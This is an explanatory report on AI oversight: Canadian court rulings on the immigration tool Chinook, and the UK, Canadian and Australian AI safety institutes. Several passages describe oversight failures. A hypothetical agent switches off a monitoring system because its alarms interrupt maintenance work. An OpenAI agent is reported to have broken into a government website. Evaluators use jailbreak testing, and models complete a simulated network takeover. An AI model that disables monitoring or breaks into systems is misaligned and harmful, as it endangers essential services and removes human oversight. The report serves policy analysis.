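CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* notes that nobody briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government did not rebut Haghshenas's description. This may explain why the judge accepted that AI was involved, which IRCC denies. Later judges have still followed the ruling, and Pushor Mitchell's *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024) cites *Khorasgani* and *Kumar* as examples. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court dismissed an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence", according to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*.

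The applicants in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024) tried harder to get that evidence. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the case, explains that one part of Chinook sorts an applicant's details into columns and another offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. The applicants asked for the underlying spreadsheet, the officer's working notes and any risk indicators.

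Justice Battista refused, holding that the spreadsheet only organised information available elsewhere and that working notes were marginal to a review of the officer's reasons. He took the risk indicators more seriously, because a separate data-mining tool might introduce bias through them, but the evidence showed that none had appeared on this file. He also warned that systematically deleting material from Chinook was not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case.

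The applicants still won because the officer's reasons ignored detailed evidence they had supplied, which made the refusal unreasonable. A November 2026 ruling followed similar logic. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that an adjudicator had relied on a citation the court called a phantom, and that the judge found this undermined the decision. Chatbots are known to invent citations, but the applicant didn't need to prove that one was responsible.

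The court's approach works well when the software's fault shows up in the reasons. It works much less well when a triage label prompts a refusal, because the officer may still write sensible reasons, and one applicant's file can't reveal the label's influence. IRCC now sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters (IRCC, *Explaining application refusals*, 2025), which helps expose faults in the reasons but does little to expose the influence of a label.

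### Whether breaching the Canadian directive can undo a decision

In reported cases, no court appears to have overturned a decision because a department failed to publish an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) or give notice under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. However, an applicant could base an argument on *Agraira v Canada* (2013). The Supreme Court of Canada held that published immigration guidelines can create a legitimate expectation that officials will follow the described procedure, if the description is clear, unambiguous and unqualified. Agraira lost on this point only because the minister had followed the procedure.

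The directive's promises of notice and an explanation look procedural in the same sense. If a department used a Level II system to refuse a benefit and gave no individual reasons, the claimant could ask a court to send the case back for a decision that complied. The doctrine guarantees only the procedure, so the department could refuse the benefit again if it gave those reasons. The duty to publish an AIA is a less promising basis for a claim because it is owed to the public at large and is less closely tied to any one decision.

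*Haghshenas* would be an obstacle, because the judge considered the use of AI irrelevant to procedural fairness and the duty of fairness owed to work permit applicants to be at the low end. A claimant who could lose an existing benefit would probably have a stronger case than someone applying for a first permit from abroad.

The courts also want clear evidence of what the software did, and a published AIA is often the best evidence an outsider can get. A department that fails to publish one therefore makes its own breach harder to litigate. Administrative Law Matters concludes that critics should put more effort into access requests and changes to legislation. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automated decisions in Canadian immigration, also favours legislation, starting with procedural protections in the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act.

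## The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government's laboratory for testing frontier models. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, or examining models before their developers release them. This depends on the developer's consent, since no law requires a company to share a model early or act on the institute's findings. In autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the institute, and early access stopped for 17 days. The British government has since proposed statutory powers over AI developers, but these powers seem to apply only where a model matters to an essential service such as energy or health.

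### Origins, staff and place in government

The institute began in 2023 as a £100 million government taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, with Hogarth as its chair. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and said it would not deal with freedom of speech.

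The AI Security Institute works on more than its new name suggests. The table paraphrases the research areas the institute lists.

| Area | What the institute studies |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much AI can help someone carry out a cyberattack |
| Safeguards | How well a developer's protections prevent misuse |
| Alignment | How reliably a model behaves as intended |
| Control | How people can oversee a model that is somewhat misaligned |
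| Autonomy | How well a model can do AI research, copy itself or evade control |
| Human influence | How AI could change people's views or reduce their autonomy |
| Societal resilience | How society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI |

Only some of the items on this list concern criminals and hostile states. Alignment, control and autonomy are about what a model might do without anyone asking it to. The institute wrote to the prime minister about this in November 2026.

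The institute gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Some of its leaders used to work for companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Leaders with that background know what to ask developers for, but may have to judge a former employer's work.

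The institute was part of DSIT, the science and technology department, and its website still places it there. Since Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, however, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, seems to have taken over AI policy. In October it issued the AI minister's statement about the institute's tests and, on the same day, a joint press release with the institute. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was the institute's interim director earlier in 2026. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

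### How a pre-deployment test runs

Before a test, the institute and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers will use, for how long, and whether its safeguards will be on. Safeguards make a big difference to the results. If a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, the testers learn that the refusal works but not what the model knows. They therefore learn more if they have both a version that rarely refuses, so they can measure its abilities, and the version customers will get, so they can try to break its safeguards.

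The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, free software that it wrote. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles each one, and a "scorer" that marks the result. For a simple test of chemistry knowledge, the solver might just give the model the question, and the scorer would compare the answer with the correct one. For a hacking test, the solver would let the model run commands repeatedly on a practice computer, and the scorer might check whether it had found a hidden password. Other safety institutes and independent testers also use Inspect, which makes it easier for them all to repeat one another's work.

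Safeguard tests rely more on people. Specialists look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising requests so that the model answers questions it should refuse. The most serious jailbreaks work on almost any harmful request, so finding just one can be enough to defeat the safeguards.

The institute then reports its findings to the developer, ideally early enough for changes before release. It says its access lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions", which remain the company's to make. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards on two of its products, and that it had fixed some of these weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, say pre-deployment tests found "dozens of vulnerabilities". This is good evidence that the tests find real faults, though the count doesn't show how serious they were or how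 many the developers fixed.

The institute publishes technical papers, selected evaluations on its blog, and a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that describes progress across many models. Developers sometimes summarise its findings in their own safety documents. Some secrecy is sensible, but no rule requires the institute to list the models it has tested or publish even a short result for each. A UK department must publish a transparency record for a chatbot that answers the public's questions, but the institute can keep its safety tests of the underlying model private.

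### A simulated attack on a company network

In March 2026 the institute published a study of how far AI agents could get through a long cyberattack on their own. Its researchers built a cyber range, a practice network that agents can attack without harming anyone, based on a company's systems. Taking over the whole network required 32 steps in order, from exploring it to stealing passwords and moving between machines. A second range imitated an industrial control system and had seven steps.

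The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They gave each the same budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that none had longer to work than the others. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single attempt reached step 22. The industrial range was much harder, and even the latest models averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

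A test that stops at 10 million tokens will make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can buy more tokens without needing more skill.

These results were out of date within weeks. In April the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Because ten attempts is a small sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 11% to 60%. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

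The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network in one important way, because no defenders were watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test does show that a model working alone could compromise a poorly defended network. It also shows why early access is useful, since testing a model before release gives defenders some time to prepare, while studying models already on sale shows what attackers can do now.

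### The interruption of access in autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access resumed after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the government's account on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, describes several weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. The work ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. Narayan doesn't mention that access had stopped. He confirms that the institute's scientists were testing the latest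 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but doesn't give the terms or duration of the arrangement or say whether American agencies will still go first.

Developers tend to finish a model shortly before they launch it, so a 17-day delay could use up most of the time available for testing.

The interruption only partly supports the case for legislation, though people often cite it. No company had decided by itself to shut the institute out. If a British law had required early access, the developers, most of them American companies with far more at stake in Washington, would have had to choose between that law and a request from their own government. A legal duty might have strengthened the UK's position in the talks, but it couldn't have guaranteed access to the models.

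Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should do more work that doesn't depend on early access. They would like Inspect to become the standard tool for companies that test AI commercially. The institute could help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK's national accreditation body could then certify firms that meet them. They also suggest research into ways to verify a developer's claims about how it built or runs a system. All this would need a political decision to widen the institute's job, and they warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks.

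When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the institute can download and test the model without asking anyone. But attackers can download it at the same time, so the institute gets no head start on them.

### The case for statutory powers

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator of AI developers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the regulator could compel a company to provide a model for testing, set conditions for its public release, and intervene when someone identifies harm. The group praised AISI's technical ability as world-class but objected that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, so the state can identify a risk but not prevent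 it.

The power to act on test results would change more than the power to compel access, which gets most of the attention. If the institute finds that a new model will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer plans to release it anyway, the institute can argue with the company, warn ministers and perhaps publish a warning. Neither the institute nor ministers can delay the launch based on those findings. A regulator with the proposed powers could require the company to fix the safeguard before release.

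Ministers have accepted part of this reasoning. Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted his advice to developers who couldn't adequately control a model's risks: "do not release the system". Developers don't currently have to follow this advice.

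Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers put forward a first set of powers, and a month later, on 18 November, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

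### Objections to compulsion

The institute's supporters have reason to be wary of giving it legal powers. Companies now give the institute what it calls "privileged access to their development approaches", which is more useful than access to a finished model. Engineers can explain what worried them during training, or which tests the model seemed to recognise. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is much less effective at getting engineers to volunteer their doubts, especially to a body that might fine their employer.

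The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for a separate regulator would partly address this, because AISI could remain a research body. The plan would work only if companies trusted that what they told AISI's researchers wouldn't go straight to the regulator. But if AISI had to keep a serious danger confidential, the gap between finding risks and preventing them would return. The law would need to specify which findings AISI must pass on.

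Another worry is that developers will release models later in Britain, or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction and argues that delays would hurt Britain's cyber defences as well as its economy, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. In October, for example, researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites.

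These percentages are weak evidence about the effect of a testing power. The UK had no such power when developers held back the 7%, so other laws or commercial reasons must explain those cases. The EU has a general law on AI, yet its figure is only four points higher, and part of that gap may also have other causes. Still, the British market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer might find it easier to skip.

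Smith's strongest point is that a British regulator would have limited power over foreign AI developers. Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. A regulator could fine a foreign company's British business or restrict its sales, but restricting sales would deprive British users of the model. It would also struggle to inspect a laboratory in California without the company's help. The threat of fines or sales restrictions would be most credible against a company with many British customers and least credible against one that publishes its weights online.

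### The October 2026 amendment

Ministers chose to work through a bill already before Parliament. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) was introduced on 12 November 2025, almost a year before the AI amendment. It updates the UK's cyber security rules for essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. Organisations covered by the rules will have to report a serious attack within 24 hours.

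In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how these rules could deal with AI. He mentioned "loss of control" risks, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, and the reporting of near misses. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Ministers will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

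Smith, who opposes the amendment, gives a much more dramatic account of the same clause, in which the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. The two accounts are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still give ministers wide powers. Nobody will know how wide these powers are in practice until the regulations are published.

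The rules would apply to a developer through its customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre relies on a model, the model and its developer could both count as a "critical supplier". That could happen even if the customer built its own system on open weights it downloaded for free, in which case the developer may have no contract with the customer and may not know it exists.

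Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent schedule maintenance, and the agent turns off a monitoring system because its alarms keep interrupting the job. An engineer notices before anyone loses power. Under the bill's ordinary rules, this near miss might go unreported. With the amendment and suitable regulations, the company could have to report it, and the government could require the developer to test whether the model tends to disable monitoring elsewhere. If a council used the same model to rank housing applications and the model treated some families unfairly, the cyber rules would not help, because no essential service had been at risk.

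**Sanctions.** The bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. For a company with turnover of £10 billion, the limit would be £400 million. The regulations will probably have to settle whether AI developers face the same maximum and which failures would count.

None of this would give AISI a general right to see a model before release, so pre-deployment testing would stay voluntary. The power depends on a link to an essential service, which an unreleased model usually lacks. The amendment therefore addresses only part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's case. It could help the government investigate after an incident and might let it order tests of models already in use.

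Smith also objects to the timing. The government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments in the House of Lords, which left Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance to debate it. The complaint is fair, given the size of the power. The Commons must approve any changes the Lords make, but such debates are usually short, and the consultation on the regulations may be a more useful chance to influence the rules. The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the government promised to pass it and announced another amendment.

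### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he had them publish the four-page letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. They wrote that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

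Their main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They were more certain that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and said there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute may be wrong about how soon AI will improve itself, but that doesn't weaken its warning about safety techniques. The warning concerns whether anyone currently has good evidence that today's methods will work on stronger systems, and the institute is well placed to judge this because it tests those methods. Its privileged access to developers also lets it see more of how they use AI in their own research than most outsiders can.

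Burnham quoted the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and told them the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
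- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The leaders' summit isn't until November of that year, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. As a first step, the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

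The Prime Minister's Office also cited £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million is more than seven times the institute's annual funding, but it also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, as well as testing frontier models. The office didn't specify the institute's share in the announcement.

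Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to OpenAI's. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. If the second and third guardrails became law, developers would have to report incidents and let outsiders check their work. For now, he was asking for voluntary cooperation, which the institute already depended on.

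### Whether the bill should cover government services

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline the week before Burnham's appearance. According to The Straits Times, Burnham told MPs that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The investigation was still under way, and the Prime Minister's Office said more cautiously that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

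The bill's new duties wouldn't have applied to the department, because the government holds its own departments to an internal cyber security strategy instead. Narayan made this argument in February to the MPs examining the bill, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He said that IT providers managed or controlled by public authorities already had to follow the strategy, which is mandatory for government organisations. But the strategy is an administrative rule, like the UK's algorithmic transparency standard, and no outside regulator can fine a department for ignoring it. A private hospital supplier could therefore face a large fine for a weakness that would lead only to questions from central government if it were found in a benefits office.

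After the attack, the government promised an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The amendment alone would not bring any service under the rules. Burnham also ordered an investigation into the attack, an expert-led review of its lessons and a rapid check of every department's defences.

Departments had already started to use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in their own software. In two pilots, according to Narayan, the Government Cyber Unit and 18 departments found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (the collections of files that make up a program), or about two and a half per repository. Departments were not legally required to take part, and claimants cannot find out whether the software that handles their benefits was checked.

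## The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a small research body inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It funds studies of AI risks, tests models jointly with other countries' institutes and publishes guidance. It cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. In June 2026 the government promised it another C$50 million, partly for evaluating models.

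### Mandate and structure

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's mandate included testing models from the start, but at the launch officials had not decided which risks to check for or whether to ask for models before release (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The institute now describes its goal as helping governments "understand and act on the risks of advanced AI systems". These risks include fraud and impersonation using AI-generated content, and systems that are dangerous or hard for people to oversee. Its web page lists research, joint testing and advice as its activities, and does not mention inspection or enforcement.

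Three organisations share the institute's work. An office in ISED handles policy and international relations, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds projects that researchers propose. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) puts CIFAR's share at C$27 million, which leaves C$23 million of the original budget for everything else. This arrangement lets the government use university experts without hiring them, but leaves less money for a permanent testing team like the UK's.

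### Research funded through CIFAR

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten were "Catalyst" projects, which try out risky ideas. The other two were longer collaborations, one on AI-generated content in the justice system and one on models that work badly for speakers of some dialects.

CIPHER, one of that year's projects, is developing software to help civil society groups detect and counter coordinated disinformation campaigns. It keeps a "human in the loop", meaning that people take part in the process. Human involvement matters because many people posting the same message may be part of a paid campaign or may just agree with one another.

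In February 2026 CIFAR added four projects on alignment (making AI behave as intended). Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The grants are part of the UK institute's Alignment Project, to which Canada had promised C$1 million in July 2025. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the promised money would cover a second year for only two of the projects at the same rate. Renewing all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million.

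Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta leads one of the four, on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). From that result, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the real figure. Over 100 million conversations with the public, the model would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use.

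CIFAR announced a further award of over C$1 million in March, for research on problems that are both social and technical. The awards from 2025 and early 2026 come to a little over C$4 million, or about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million. The programme also uses its funding to help Canada's three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal, hire safety researchers.

### Government projects and joint testing

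The government-directed stream had begun 13 projects by late 2025, according to a briefing note for the AI minister. They include work on deepfake detection, robot safety, autonomous AI agents and benchmarks. The note doesn't include budgets or results, so this stream is much harder to judge than CIFAR's.

The institute also tests models with its counterparts abroad. In a multilingual exercise led by Singapore, members of the international network tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages. They wrote prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and others that tried to get around the models' safeguards. Translating these produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

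The testers used both another AI model and human reviewers to grade whether the models' answers were safe. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The reliability of the AI grader also varied, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test cheaply in many languages, because a model may look safe in Telugu only because the grader fails to recognise a harmful answer.

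Canada's contribution is useful because many people there speak these languages at home, and a developer that tests mainly in English could miss such faults. But the models were already public, so the exercise did not require the kind of access the UK institute negotiates before a release.

Another exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the work, and Canada took part. The exercise was meant to improve shared methods of testing agents, not to certify any particular agent as safe.

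### Guidance for evaluators

In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute published the essay *What information should AI evaluators share?* It advises evaluators to explain a test's purpose and method, and to record the model's version and settings, who or what graded the answers, and how often humans checked an automated grader.

It also recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, which shows how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. By the same method, a rival with 87 correct answers has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the rival may not be better. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 600 questions before a four-point gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

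Two models can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap somewhat, so overlap is only a rough guide. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should compare their answers question by question.

The essay divides the audience for results into three groups. The public gets enough to understand the findings, trusted bodies such as other safety institutes can get more sensitive material, and the developer may need full details of any weakness to fix it. Evaluators should also keep a large part of a test set private. Otherwise developers may train later models on the questions, and a high score will no longer show that a model can handle new ones.

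Finally, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. This applies to the institute itself, which has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models. The federal government also plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. If the institute publishes a test of a Cohere model, readers will need to know about the memorandum and the planned investment.

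### After the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

When the government set up the institute, it was also trying to pass a general AI law. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The act would not have covered federal departments. It was still in committee in November 2024, and it lapsed on 6 January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

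The government has not introduced a replacement. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* sets out the narrower measures the government has chosen instead. Parliament has passed laws on sexual deepfakes and AI-enabled election misinformation. Bill C-34 would require social media and chatbot services to protect children, and Bill C-36 would reform privacy law for companies.

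The same paper opened a consultation in summer 2026 on whether further rules are needed. The consultation covers labelling AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with AI, publishing information about AI systems, and tracking serious incidents and AI agents. The government says its AI strategy commits it to work on transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes", which the consultation will help decide. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, had already criticised the strategy in June for lacking concrete timelines for safety regulation.

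Canada has no general AI law, so the institute's options when it finds a danger depend on where the danger arises. It could report a medical device whose model gave unsafe advice to the health regulator, which has powers over such devices. But if it found that a general chatbot could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, it could only issue warnings, like its UK counterpart. Canada has a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build or use generative AI, but only the companies that signed it have promised to follow it.

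### OpenAI's protocols

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, news emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company's chief executive, and OpenAI agreed to report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* says that in March 2026 Solomon planned to ask the institute to examine the report and advise him.

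In April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing its own report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. He promised that "we will get accountability". The institute does not appear to have made the report public by early December.

This episode shows that a minister can get a company to cooperate under enough public pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the government can get access to models. Reading OpenAI's procedures might reveal when staff are supposed to call the police, but testers would have to run realistic conversations through the software to learn whether it flags the right ones. One agreement after a shooting also would not oblige OpenAI, or any other developer, to cooperate next time.

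### Changes to its budget, access and leadership in 2026

The extra C$50 million comes from ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 4 June. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". This makes model testing more prominent in the institute's work, but the commitment has no stated period and comes with no legal powers.

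The institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart in July, and on 13 October Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security. According to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and will share more sensitive information through intelligence channels. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This could help Canada learn from tests it can't run itself. But the UK depends on developers' consent for its own access, and may not be free to share everything they tell it.

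On 9 November Canada signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security with France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The pledge could give the Canadian institute a reason to ask companies for models to test, but it doesn't guarantee that Canada will do any of the testing.

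There is no sign that the leadership has changed. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, became co-directors of the CIFAR programme in December 2024 and still held the posts in February 2026. The institute's web page doesn't name anyone in charge of the federal office, so outsiders might not notice a change there.

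### Views on its size and focus

The original budget averages C$10 million a year. The UK institute's £66 million is roughly 12 times as large, at about C$120 million using the exchange rate Canada used when it joined the Alignment Project. If Canada spread the new money over five years on top of the original budget, the British budget would still be six times as large.

The government defends this approach as a way to use researchers and partnerships Canada already has. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who advises the government, said at the launch that the institute would "certainly help our research ecosystem". This is a good argument for the grants, but it is less persuasive for testing new frontier models, which requires enough computing power to run long tests and staff who can start as soon as a developer offers access. According to *National AI institutes get funding and talent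 boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), the June strategy also set aside C$130 million to commercialise AI research, more than twice what it promised the institute.

People involved in the institute's early days also emphasised different risks. Melika Carroll of Cohere wanted it to concentrate on "real-world risk and applications". She argued that start-ups would be more willing to spend time on tests if these covered their customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias, and if governments recognised one another's results. Elissa Strome, who runs CIFAR's national AI strategy programme, also considered bias and disinformation urgent but said the institute "can't ignore" the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival.

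The grants so far cover both kinds of risk, but Carroll's argument is only a partial guide to what should be tested. Customers have good reason to ask whether a product leaks their data. They have much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, since most of the harm would fall on other people. A publicly funded institute is better placed to run that test, provided it can get access to the models.

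## Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a branch of the federal industry department. It studies advanced AI, helps to test it and advises the rest of government. The institute opened on 2 June 2026 with A$29.8 million over four years and no legal powers. The government had dropped a plan for binding rules on high-risk AI the year before, and expected existing regulators to deal with any harm the institute found. Sixteen days after the opening, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics website, and the government learned of it only in September. The government now plans a separate AI safety regulator that could penalise developers.

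### From the announcement to the opening

Australia promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, acknowledged at a press conference with Ayres, the industry minister. The two announced it 18 months later, on 25 November 2025. The funding followed on 2 December with the National AI Plan, which also covers data centres, business adoption and skills. In the accompanying press release, *National AI Plan*, Charlton and Ayres put the funding at A$29.9 million and promised that the institute would start in early 2026.

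The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of ministerial briefings that the department released under freedom of information law, gives the slightly lower figure of A$29.8 million. After the four years, the institute is to get A$7.9 million a year, only slightly more than the initial average of about A$7.5 million.

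A senior official cleared the first briefing the day before the announcement. The department had people monitoring AI risks and working with other countries' institutes, but it still had to recruit technical staff and a senior executive, and buy computer systems for testing. It planned to start its own tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026. The institute opened about a month after that date.

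Charlton announced the institute's opening at a business summit in Canberra. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that he cited surveys in which only 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 36% trusted it. He warned that low trust could slow investment. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads the institute.

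### Three goals and four teams

Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* page sets out three goals:

- study and test the latest AI models, and the products built on them
- help regulators and other public bodies deal with new risks and harms
- influence how AI is developed, used and governed internationally, in Australia's interests.

The February 2026 briefing divides this work among four teams.

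| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Tracks new AI developments, the risks they bring and the harm they cause |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Tests advanced systems and researches how they fail |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advises agencies and regulators; works with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | Handles requests from public bodies and tracks what regulators do about each risk |

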